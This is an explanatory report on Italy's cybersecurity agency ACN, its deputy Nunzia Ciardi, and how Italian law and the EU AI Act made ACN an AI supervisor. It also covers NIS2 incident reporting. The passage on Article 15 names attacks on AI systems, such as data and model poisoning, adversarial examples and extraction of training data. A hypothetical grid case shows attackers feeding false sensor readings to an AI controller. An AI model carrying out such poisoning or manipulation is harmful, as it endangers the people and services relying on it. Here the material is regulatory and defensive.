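# Nunzia Ciardi, Italy's cybersecurity agency and the regulation of AI

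## Ciardi, the cybersecurity agency and its work before the AI law, 2021 to 2024

Nunzia Ciardi is deputy director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, ACN), which the government set up under the Prime Minister's office in 2021. ACN responds to cyberattacks on Italian companies and public bodies, tests and certifies technology, and enforces European rules on network security. In the autumn of 2025, Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, also made it one of two national authorities for artificial intelligence. By then ACN had worked in cybersecurity for four years, and Ciardi had been there for nearly all of that time.

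### From the Postal Police to ACN

Ciardi has a law degree and a career of more than thirty years, according to 5G Italy's speaker biography, *Nunzia Ciardi*. Before joining ACN, she was the first woman to run the Postal and Communications Police, the State Police branch that deals with crime on computer networks. Its two thousand specialists investigate hacking, financial cybercrime, cyberterrorism and child sexual abuse material online, and protect the computer systems behind critical infrastructure, according to Womentech's *Nunzia Ciardi*. While the police look for offenders, ACN helps victims get their systems running again and tries to make the next attack harder.

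Ciardi became the agency's deputy director on 16 September 2021, three months after the decree that founded it. She still held the post in mid-November 2026, according to Zazoom's *Ciardi* (2026), a digest of an article in la Repubblica. The decree limits the deputy's term to four years and allows a renewal of up to four more, so Ciardi is past her first term and can stay until September 2029 at the latest.

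The agency's director general is Andrea Quacivi, formerly chief executive of Sogei, the finance ministry's IT company. The Council of Ministers appointed him on 22 May 2026, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 175 del 22 maggio 2026* (2026), a reprint of the government's communiqué. He is the third person in the job, after the professor Roberto Baldoni and the prefect Bruno Frattasi, according to Startmag's *Who is Andrea Quacivi, the new head of the Cybersecurity Agency*. In late November, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported his appeal to chief executives and senior officials to fix outdated, vulnerable systems at once.

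The deputy's decision-making power depends largely on the director. The agency's organisation rules, the *Regolamento di organizzazione e funzionamento dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2021), were published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official gazette, in December 2021. Under them, the director general legally represents ACN, signs its contracts, and adopts its plans, budget and staff appointments after consulting the deputy. The deputy helps to run the agency, supervises the departments the director assigns by written order, and stands in when the director is away. With a specific delegation, the deputy can also chair ACN's standing committees, including the Nucleo per la cybersicurezza, which deals with cyber crises.

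Those rules give the deputy no separate power to issue binding measures. Decisions of the director general, such as ACN's *Determinazione del Direttore generale dell’Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026), set out how thousands of organisations must use the agency's online platform and what information they must provide. An interview with Ciardi shows how one of the agency's two top officials thinks, but it is not legally binding.

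### Why Italy built the agency

Before 2021, Italy divided responsibility for cybersecurity among several state bodies. Under a 2018 decree implementing the EU's first network security directive, each ministry supervised its own sectors, and the department that coordinates the secret services was the contact point for other member states. Mario Draghi's government replaced this system with a single authority by decree-law on 14 June 2021. The government argued in its report to Parliament that digitalisation had connected supply chains, public offices and citizens in new ways (Camera dei deputati, *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82*, 2021).

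The research services of both houses also gave more practical reasons for founding the agency in their dossier on the bill, the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di cybersicurezza* (2021). The government wanted cybersecurity close to the intelligence services but separate from them, so that the new agency could work under quicker procedures than those for classified matters. There was also a financial reason, since founding the agency was a milestone in Italy's EU-funded recovery plan, which set aside about €620 million for cybersecurity.

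Vittorio Colao, the innovation minister at the time, still describes the aim as an authority with strong technical and operational capacity that could help both the state and private firms, but he is less sure about the result. Pace (2026), in *Serve un’accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker*, reports his view that the field needs more engineers and computer scientists and fewer lawyers and economists. His complaint reflects a tension between ACN's technical and regulatory work, because nearly every law since 2021 has given the agency more rules to enforce.

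ACN answers to the Prime Minister, who has sole overall direction of cybersecurity policy and appoints and removes the agency's director and deputy. Certifico's *DL 14 giugno 2021 n. 82* (2024), a consolidated text of the founding decree, shows that this arrangement was still in force in November 2024. The Prime Minister can delegate the other functions, which the undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano now holds. According to Perrone's *Cybersecurity changes*, Mantovano had the main say in the change of leadership when Frattasi resigned in May 2026, almost a year early and for "personal reasons". Parliament has less control. The Prime Minister informs its committees before making appointments and sends it a yearly report.

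Within those limits, ACN has considerable freedom to run itself. It has its own legal personality, budget and staff rules, and it pays salaries at Bank of Italy rates. Part of its income can come from the fines it imposes. But it is much less independent than the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, which takes no direction from the government.

ACN's operational core is CSIRT Italia, the national computer security incident response team, which receives reports of attacks, sends out warnings and supports victims. The agency is also the national authority for cybersecurity certification. Its testing centre examines hardware and software before ministries and companies install them in networks whose failure would endanger national security. In 2025 the tests found dozens of previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to ACN's *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026). The agency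 also inspects organisations that fall under the EU's network security rules and fines those that break them. Of its functions, this is the most similar to the work of an AI authority, though the AI rules are designed differently.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the use of systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them serious harm. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or works as a safety component in an electricity grid, must meet set requirements before a company may put them on the market. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes are lighter and require disclosure, so that people know they are talking to a machine or looking at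 a synthetic image. The Act places almost no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which the European Commission supervises directly.

The duties then depend on a company's role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in the course of its work. For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties. It must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

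Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements. Often the provider checks this itself, but some systems need an outside certifier. Each state must therefore name two kinds of national authority. A *notifying authority* approves and monitors the certifiers. A *market surveillance authority* checks the systems once they are on sale or in use, and can order corrections or impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the *single point of contact* for the EU and the public. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, but in July an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

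### NIS2, the job ACN already had

ACN's main work as a regulator comes from NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, which covers the cybersecurity of organisations that society depends on. Italy passed Legislative Decree 138/2024 in September 2024 to implement the directive. The decree makes ACN the competent authority, and the ministries assist it in their own sectors.

The directive covers eighteen sectors, from energy, transport, banking and health to food, chemicals and parts of manufacturing. It generally applies to organisations in those sectors that are at least medium-sized, which usually means fifty employees or more. Some, such as telecoms operators, are covered whatever their size. The law divides covered organisations into *essential* and *important* entities, by sector and size. ACN can inspect an essential entity at any time, but normally acts against an important one only after signs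 of a breach.

Organisations first had to work out for themselves whether the law covered them and register on ACN's platform. More than 30,000 declared that it did. After checking, ACN put the number for 2025 at over 21,800, far more than under the old rules. Manufacturing is the largest group, with over 4,000, followed by food with over 3,000; energy, health, digital infrastructure and IT service management have over 2,000 each. An organisation can ask to be excluded if the size rule affects it disproportionately. About 1,600 did, and ACN agreed in 31 per cent of cases.

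Once on the list, an organisation must manage its security risks in every area the law names, including incident handling, backups and recovery, supplier security, staff training, encryption and access control. ACN sets detailed baseline measures, which are stricter for essential entities. Directors must approve and oversee the measures themselves and take training, and they are responsible for breaches of the law. If an essential entity ignores ACN's orders, the agency can temporarily bar its managers from running it.

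For a significant incident, roughly one that causes or could cause serious disruption, financial loss or damage to others, the organisation reports to CSIRT Italia in stages:

- **Within 24 hours** of learning of the incident, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could feel the effects.
- **Within 72 hours**, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact.
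- **Within one month** of that notification, it sends a final report with the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, a progress report takes its place and the final one follows later.

The maximum fine for an essential entity is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity it is €7 million or 1.4 per cent, and for a public administration it is €125,000.

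ACN phased in these duties. The 2026 dates in this timetable apply to the first large group of organisations, which learned in April 2025 that they were on the list. Organisations added later get the same nine and eighteen months, counted from the day of their notice.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 to April 2025 | Organisations register; ACN checks the declarations and draws up the list |
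| 30 April 2025 | Incident reporting starts early for some already regulated operators, including large telecoms companies |
| January 2026 | Incident reporting starts for the first intake (nine months after notice) |
| October 2026 | Baseline security measures fall due for the first intake (eighteen months after notice) |
| From January 2027 | ACN raises its requirements step by step and expands supervision |

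The reporting duty has already changed which incidents ACN learns about. In the first half of 2026 the agency received 1,160 notifications, 953 of them from organisations under NIS2, and 690 of those were first-time reports. Ciardi gave the figures in an interview, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ciardi (Acn): “More reports on cyber risk”* (2026). Over the same months ACN handled 2,171 incidents, 47 per cent more than a year earlier, which Ciardi put down mainly to better reporting and detection. Her explanation is plausible, since recorded ransomware attacks fell from 206 to 181 and attacks that flood a website with traffic fell by 32 per cent. But because the duty did not apply a year earlier, the comparison cannot show how much of the rise comes from new attacks and how much from attacks that would previously have gone unreported. The security measures are harder to judge, because the October deadline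 has only just passed and ACN's fuller supervision has yet to begin.

### Organisations and products

NIS2 regulates organisations, while the AI Act regulates products and their use. If an electricity distributor buys an AI system to help keep its grid stable, NIS2 requires it to secure all the networks and systems behind its service, including the AI, which is treated like any other software. The firm that built the AI may be too small for NIS2 to cover. Under the AI Act, that firm has the heaviest duties whatever its size, because it is the provider of what is probably a high-risk system. The distributor also has duties under the AI Act as a deployer, but only for that system.

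The two laws also address different harms. A recruitment tool that nobody has hacked, and that works exactly as its maker intended, can still reject women for no good reason, which is a matter for the AI Act rather than NIS2. If ransomware hits a hospital's booking system, only NIS2 applies. The laws overlap when someone attacks or corrupts an AI system that an essential service relies on, and ACN's experience is most useful in those cases. It is harder to apply elsewhere. Under NIS2 the agency works from a register of organisations whose sector and size it knows. A market surveillance authority starts with an AI system, whose maker may be abroad and whose users may work in trades that ACN has never inspected.

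## How the 2025 AI law made ACN an AI authority

ACN's role in AI comes from a bill that Giorgia Meloni's government presented to the Senate on 20 May 2024. The bill already named the two agencies that now share that role, ACN and AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale), which is responsible for the digital public administration. Over the next sixteen months, Parliament kept both agencies, defined their roles more precisely and gave roles to other bodies as well.

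### From bill to law

The Senate approved the bill on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, so it returned to the Senate, which passed it in September. The President signed it as Law 132/2025 on 23 September, and it took effect on 10 October. Under the AI Act, member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, so Italy was about ten weeks late.

The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) sets out the government's original bill and the two chambers' versions side by side in a table.

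| Subject | Government bill, May 2024 | Senate, March 2025 | Chamber, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgID and ACN | List of tasks; formal designation left to a later decree | Formal AI Act titles in the law itself | No change |
| Financial supervisors | No mention | Market surveillance of AI in financial services | No change |
| Bodies whose existing powers stay intact | Garante | Garante | Garante and Agcom, the communications authority |
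| Servers for public-sector AI | No rule | Must be in Italy | Rule deleted |
| Ministers' committee on AI bodies | None | None | New committee |

The formal titles that the Senate added to the bill mattered most for ACN. The original bill would have given the government a year to make the designation under the AI Act by decree. The Senate put the designation in the law itself so that Italy would not have to wait, according to the Camera dei deputati's research dossier (2025).

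The Senate wanted all AI for public use, except in military operations abroad, to run on servers in Italy, but this rule lasted three months. The dossier questioned whether it complied with EU law on the free movement of services and data, and noted that the AI Act has no such requirement. The government then proposed the amendment that removed the rule, according to the Camera dei deputati's budget dossier on the bill (2025). Article 5 still lets public purchasing platforms favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres.

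### Article 20, clause by clause

Article 20 gives both agencies their main roles under the law. Its first paragraph, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), makes AgID responsible for promoting AI innovation and for approving and monitoring the organisations that certify AI systems. ACN is responsible for supervising the systems themselves, including inspections and penalties.

The law gives ACN this task "also" in order to protect cybersecurity. The word "also" extends ACN's remit to systems that are safe from hackers but treat people unfairly. The same paragraph makes ACN responsible for promoting AI where it concerns cybersecurity.

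The agencies jointly set up and run *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies can develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance before selling them. The agencies must consult the Ministry of Defence on systems with both civilian and military uses, and the Ministry of Justice on systems for the courts. Financial firms keep a separate testing scheme that dates from 2021.

The second paragraph names AgID as the notifying authority and ACN as the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact with the EU institutions. But the Bank of Italy, Consob (which supervises the stock market) and Ivass (which supervises insurers) are the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI in their own fields. Under the AI Act, their role covers only systems directly linked to a financial service. The Bank of Italy would therefore check the software a bank uses to decide who gets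 a loan, while the software the same bank uses to screen job applicants would presumably fall to ACN.

The third paragraph requires the two agencies to cooperate with each other and with the rest of the public administration, and creates a coordinating committee in the Prime Minister's office. The committee's members are the directors general of ACN and AgID and the head of the Prime Minister's department for digital transformation. Senior representatives of the three financial supervisors attend when the committee discusses matters that concern them. Quacivi holds ACN's seat as director general, so Ciardi would normally attend only in his place.

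The research dossier suggested that Parliament at least outline how this committee would work, but Parliament did not. The law has no rules on voting, how often the committee meets, or what happens if ACN and AgID disagree. Since all three members come from bodies under the Prime Minister, a serious disagreement would probably go to the Prime Minister.

The fourth paragraph leaves the powers of the Garante and Agcom unchanged. The Garante can still investigate an AI system that misuses personal data, and Agcom remains the national coordinator for the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Neither has a seat on the committee. ACN and the Garante can therefore investigate the same AI product separately, and Article 20 does not specify which goes first or what information they must share with each other.

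A final paragraph gives AgID a representative on the Nucleo per la cybersicurezza, the crisis body based at ACN.

### Promoting AI while supervising it

Article 18 amends ACN's founding decree to give the agency the task of promoting and developing initiatives that use AI to strengthen national cybersecurity, including through agreements with private companies. The government's bill had mentioned only public-private partnerships. The Senate broadened the wording because that term has a narrow meaning in Italian procurement law and had already caused uncertainty about which agreements ACN could sign.

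Article 28 also lets ACN join private partners in consortia, foundations and companies, with the Prime Minister's permission. Article 23 authorises the investment of up to €1 billion from an existing venture capital fund in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecoms. It also gives ACN representation on the governing bodies of the investment funds involved.

ACN's roles create a possible conflict of interest. It could help oversee a fund that invests in an AI company, sign an agreement to use that company's product, and later have to decide whether to fine the company. Many regulators also promote the industry they supervise, and careful separation between departments can reduce the problem. Law 132/2025 does not require such separation inside ACN.

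ACN also helps write the *national AI strategy* under Article 19. The Prime Minister's digital department drafts it in agreement with ACN and AgID, after consulting the ministers for business, universities and defence. A committee of ministers must approve a strategy at least every two years, and Parliament receives a yearly report on progress. The strategy published in July 2024 covers 2024 to 2026. The Chamber added a separate committee to this article to coordinate the AI work of foundations and other bodies that the state funds or oversees. ACN and AgID may attend its meetings if invited.

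### The mandate for further decrees

Article 20 made ACN the supervisor but left out most of the procedures a supervisor needs. Article 24 gave the government twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to supply them by legislative decree. Parliament's committees, the joint conference of central, regional and local government, and the data protection authority (the Garante) had to give an opinion first. The Garante gave its opinion on the draft on 29 July 2026, six days before the government approved the final version (Garante Privacy, 2026).

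The article also required the decree to give ACN and AgID all the supervisory, inspection and sanctioning powers in the AI Act, within the roles that Article 20 assigns them. The decree had to let the market surveillance authority demand information from providers, inspect them remotely or on site without warning, and check real-world tests of high-risk systems. It also had to keep fines within the AI Act's limits. The mandate covered other matters too, such as AI training in schools and professions and rules for police use of AI.

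Parliament gave the agencies no new money for this work. Under Articles 24 and 27, they must manage with the staff and funds they already have. Article 70 of the AI Act, however, requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. ACN has the cybersecurity specialists, but it has had much less reason to employ people who can tell whether an exam-marking system treats pupils fairly.

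### Does the national security exclusion cover ACN's own AI?

Article 6 excludes certain national security activities from Law 132/2025. The exclusion covers the development and use of AI by the intelligence services, by the armed forces for national defence, and by the police against certain crimes such as terrorism. It applies to ACN only for cybersecurity and resilience work that protects national security in cyberspace.

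The exclusion clearly covers some of ACN's own uses of AI, such as a tool that searches ministry networks for intruders working for a foreign state. It almost certainly does not cover software that ranks applicants for an office job at ACN. A system that sorts incident reports from food companies is harder to place, because it serves cybersecurity in general and may have little to do with national security. Parliament's research dossier summarises the exclusion as covering AI for cybersecurity, without mentioning the required link to national security, but the article itself is narrower.

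Excluded work must still respect constitutional rights and must not interfere with democratic life. If ACN's use of personal data creates a high risk for people, the agency must assess the impact and consult the Garante beforehand. Article 6 also calls for a separate regulation on ACN's AI activities. The Prime Minister issues it on a proposal from ACN's director general, after an opinion from the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services.

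Article 6 cannot exempt ACN from the AI Act, because an EU regulation takes precedence over Italian law. The Act itself exempts systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. If ACN used one high-risk system for both national security and ordinary administration, the Act would still apply to the ordinary use. ACN would then supervise itself, since Article 20 does not name another market surveillance authority for that case. The Garante could examine only the part that involved personal data.

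### The dispute over independence

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". ACN answers to the Prime Minister, and AgID also works under the government's direction. No clause in Law 132/2025 stops the government from instructing either agency on an individual AI case.

The disagreement is about what "independently" means. It could mean that an authority must stand outside the government, as the Garante does, or that a government agency is acceptable if it decides its cases impartially. EU data protection law avoids this ambiguity by requiring "complete independence" and forbidding supervisors to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act's general rule is less strict.

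The Garante argued for the stricter reading before the government presented its bill. Its *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i. a* (2024), sent on 25 March, argues from the Act's purpose that AI can affect almost any fundamental right, so the bodies that supervise it should meet strict standards of independence. The Garante proposed that Italy give it the job because it already met those standards and had experience with automated decisions. It also warned that separate authorities would cause conflicts over who was responsible and extra paperwork for companies.

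The Garante was asking for more power for itself, and its point about paperwork does not concern independence. Its best argument rests on Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which has a special rule for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. The Garante read the rule as reserving supervision of these systems for data protection authorities. That slightly overstates the rule, because the Act also allows another authority that meets the same conditions, but those conditions include complete independence, which ACN does not have.

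The Garante was more restrained when the government asked for its opinion on the bill. Its *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), issued on 2 August, approved the bill with conditions. The Garante "took note" of the choice of ACN and AgID but stood by its earlier view. It asked for a seat on the coordinating committee, the files of any case involving personal data, and the role in Article 74(8). Nine months later its president complained that Parliament had ignored these points. Stanzione's *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025) repeated the requests to the Chamber. The final law does not include them.

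A civil society coalition also wanted a different kind of authority. In Hermes Center's *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), it proposed a new independent body with technical expertise and a formal role for the public. In *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, the legal scholar Villani (2024) links the authorities' impartiality to the protection of fundamental rights. But she shows that other countries made very different early choices. The Netherlands picked its data protection authority, Austria its telecoms regulator, and Spain a new AI agency. Spain's agency is attached to a ministry, so Italy is not alone in using a body close to the government.

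The European Commission's objection carries more weight, because the Commission can take a member state to court for breaking EU law. On 5 November 2024 it sent Italy a *detailed opinion*, a formal objection to a draft law, which the government must answer. According to Hermes Center (2025), which learned of the opinion from Senate committee records, the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities needed the level of independence set by Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Article 74(8) refers to the same directive, which suggests the objection is strongest for the systems in that article, although Hermes Center describes it as applying to the national AI authorities in general.

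The government kept ACN as its choice for market surveillance authority, and the Senate confirmed it four months after the Commission's opinion. Neither chamber added any guarantee of independence. The choice is defensible for most AI products, because Article 70 does not expressly forbid a government agency and the Prime Minister has little obvious reason to interfere when ACN examines a private company's hiring software. It is much harder to defend when the police or a ministry uses the system, because ACN would be checking the same government that appoints its leadership. Law 132/2025 does not name an independent authority for those cases, and the mandate in Article 24 did not require the government to choose one.

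## From designation to powers: the 2026 decree, the AI Act and NIS2

The government supplied the missing procedures in Legislative Decree 179/2026, which took effect on 23 October 2026. The decree also settles part of the dispute over independence by putting the Garante in charge of high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. But in July the EU postponed its high-risk rules, so most of ACN's AI work will not start until December 2027.

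### From draft to decree

The Council of Ministers gave the draft its preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, together with a second AI decree. The first decree covers AI training and the powers of the authorities, according to Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026). The second covers police use of AI and liability, which are outside ACN's mandate. It has applied since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

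Parliament received the first draft on 3 July as no. 421. In a covering letter, the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked the committees to treat it as urgent even though four required opinions had not arrived. One of the four was ACN's (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The Garante adopted its opinion on 14 July and publicised it in its newsletter on 29 July (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026). The joint conference of central, regional and local government gave its opinion on 20 July. The government approved the final text on 4 August.

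Publication took another two months. The decree is dated 7 October and appeared in Gazzetta Ufficiale no. 234 on 8 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. Parliament's mandate was due to expire two days later.

Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026) reports that the final decree has 54 articles; the draft had 51. The articles on ACN's role (5, 6 and 14 to 16), AgID and the financial supervisors kept their numbers, so the three extra articles probably come later in the text. Studio Cataldi confirms how the final decree divides the work between the authorities. The more detailed rules on cooperation and costs described below come from the draft.

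### Who supervises which systems

As the general market surveillance authority, ACN supervises any AI system that the decree does not assign to another authority. The financial supervisors keep the role that Law 132/2025 gave them, and Article 9 of the draft requires ACN to work with them when it examines a bank's other AI systems.

The Garante's role covers only the high-risk systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. According to the government's explanatory report, this includes biometric systems only when they are used for policing, border control, justice or democratic processes. ACN would therefore still oversee a shop's use of facial recognition on its customers under the AI Act, although the Garante could still act under data protection law.

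This addresses the strongest objection to ACN, that a government agency would be checking the government's own police, but does not remove the problem entirely. Under the draft, ACN still supervises police and court systems that are not high-risk, though it must collaborate with the Garante. The Garante also still has no seat on the coordinating committee, which can give the authorities common guidance on their agreements with each other.

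If a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a lift, toy or medical device, contains AI, Article 8 of the draft requires ACN and the ministry or agency responsible for the product to carry out their checks jointly. If they disagree about which authority is competent, the business ministry convenes a technical meeting to settle it.

### How ACN can act against a system

Anyone may lodge a complaint with ACN under the AI Act, and ACN may also open a case on its own initiative. In 2028, for example, a job applicant could complain that a company's recruitment software marks women down.

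ACN would probably begin with documents. It can require the provider to hand over the technical documentation and give it access to the data used to train and test the system. To obtain the source code, ACN must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and that testing and the provider's documents have not been enough.

As the mandate required, the draft also lets ACN inspect the company without warning, remotely or on site. *Regolamento (UE) 2019/1020* (Parlamento europeo e Consiglio dell'Unione europea, 2019), the EU's general law on product checks, adds powers such as buying a product under a false identity and taking it apart. For inspections, ACN can draw on the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, which has far more officers across the country than ACN.

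If ACN finds that the software breaks the rules and puts people's rights at risk, it orders the company to correct the software, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. ACN sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, ACN can ban or restrict the software in Italy. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the software too.

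A fine can be added to these orders, up to the AI Act's usual limit of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Giving ACN false or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. In each case, the limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

ACN needs staff for all of this work. The 2021 founding decree gave it an initial 300 posts and allocated it €110 million for 2026 and €122 million a year from 2027. That money funds the whole agency, and Law 132/2025 added nothing for AI. Under the draft, companies whose products fail a check would pay for the check, which would give ACN a small source of income. The Prime Minister would have 90 days from the decree's entry into force to set the rates. If the final text kept that deadline, it expires on 21 January 2027.

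With so few resources, ACN will have to choose its cases carefully. Proving that a document is missing is much quicker than testing whether recruitment software discriminates, which may take months, so there is a real risk that ACN's early cases will be about paperwork.

### What the Digital Omnibus postpones

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies would use to meet them were late, and the Commission proposed more time. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed, and the Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

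The political agreement behind the regulation set two new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, exam marking or running an electricity grid. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

The transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content went ahead on 2 August 2026, as Fabi (2026) explains in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*. Two more changes followed on 2 December, according to Tremolada (2026) in *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*. The EU now bans AI systems used to make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. A grace period also ended for generators that were on the market before August, which must now mark their output as synthetic.

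| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 23 October 2026 | Italy's decree on the powers of its AI authorities |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking duty for older generators |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems classified by their use |
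| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

At the end of 2026, ACN can enforce the bans and the transparency rules. It could fine an Italian insurer whose customer service chatbot passes for a human. It has a smaller role in supervising ChatGPT, because the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ACN probably cannot fine breaches that ended before 23 October either, because Italian law does not allow an administrative fine under a rule that came into force after the conduct.

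The delay gives ACN a year to recruit and train. Until then, people rejected by biased hiring software must rely on older laws, chiefly those on discrimination and data protection. The Garante's new role is also delayed, because it covers only high-risk systems.

### Security requirements and incident reports

Article 15 of the AI Act is the part of the high-risk rules closest to ACN's existing work. It requires high-risk systems to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

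*Robustness* means that the system copes with errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other machines. A backup or a fail-safe mode can help. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that its biased output becomes its future training data.

*Cybersecurity* means resistance to outsiders who try to change what the system does. Besides ordinary hacking, Article 15 names several attacks that are particular to AI:

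- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on which the system trains. Model poisoning does the same to a ready-made component that the provider builds in.
- Adversarial examples are inputs made to cause a mistake, such as sensor readings altered just enough for a grid controller to misjudge the load on a line.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret, such as personal data from the training set.

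The provider must take measures, where appropriate to the risk, to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. NIS2 covers all of an electricity company's systems, but it does not mention poisoned training data. A company could have good passwords, backups and staff training and still run a model that somebody corrupted before delivery.

Article 73 requires the provider to report *serious incidents* to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

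1. a death or serious harm to somebody's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. ACN has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

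### An attack on an electricity distributor in 2028

An imaginary case shows how the two laws work together. In January 2028, an electricity distributor with a turnover of €2 billion buys a newly released AI system that reroutes power when a line fails. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, and the new rules apply to it because it came onto the market after 2 December 2027. An older system would be exempt unless its design later changed significantly.

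Attackers get in through a maintenance account and feed the system false sensor readings. It disconnects healthy lines, and 200,000 homes lose power for nine hours. The distributor discovers the attack at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March and tells the provider the same day.

| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Under which law |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Distributor | The provider, then ACN as market surveillance authority | AI Act, if the incident is serious |
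| Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m. | Distributor | CSIRT Italia: early warning | NIS2 |
| Wednesday 8 March | Provider | ACN as market surveillance authority | AI Act, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | Distributor | CSIRT Italia: full notification | NIS2 |
| Thursday 16 March | Provider | ACN as market surveillance authority | AI Act, if somebody died |
| Tuesday 21 March | Provider | ACN as market surveillance authority | AI Act, for other serious incidents |
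| 9 April | Distributor | CSIRT Italia: final report | NIS2 |

NIS2 would certainly require reports, because a nine-hour outage for 200,000 homes is plainly significant. Reporting under the AI Act depends on whether the disruption was "irreversible". The power came back the same evening, so the provider could argue that it was not, and that the two-day deadline did not apply. If nobody was hurt and no property was seriously damaged, Article 73 might not require a report. ACN would still learn of the attack through CSIRT Italia. If the distributor has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must also warn the provider and ACN and stop using the system.

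Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. This exception depends on the *provider's* duties, so the distributor's NIS2 reports do not exempt the software firm. If the distributor had built the system itself, it would be the provider and could argue that its NIS2 reports were enough.

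A separate software firm has a weaker case under NIS2, which covers disruption to a company's own services, not harm its products cause elsewhere. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may be a better match. It requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. But the AI Act does not list the laws that count as equivalent, and a firm that guesses wrong will miss a deadline. Until this is clarified, it is safer to report under both the AI Act and the other law.

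Italy could make this easier, since the main reports all reach ACN. Articles 7 to 12 of the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo*, provide for agreements between authorities and a rapid response to serious incidents, but they do not create one form that would satisfy both laws.

### The fines, and whether ACN can impose two

Neither law punishes a company simply for being attacked. ACN would have to show that the company neglected a duty. The limits for the distributor are:

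- **AI Act:** 3 per cent of €2 billion, or €60 million
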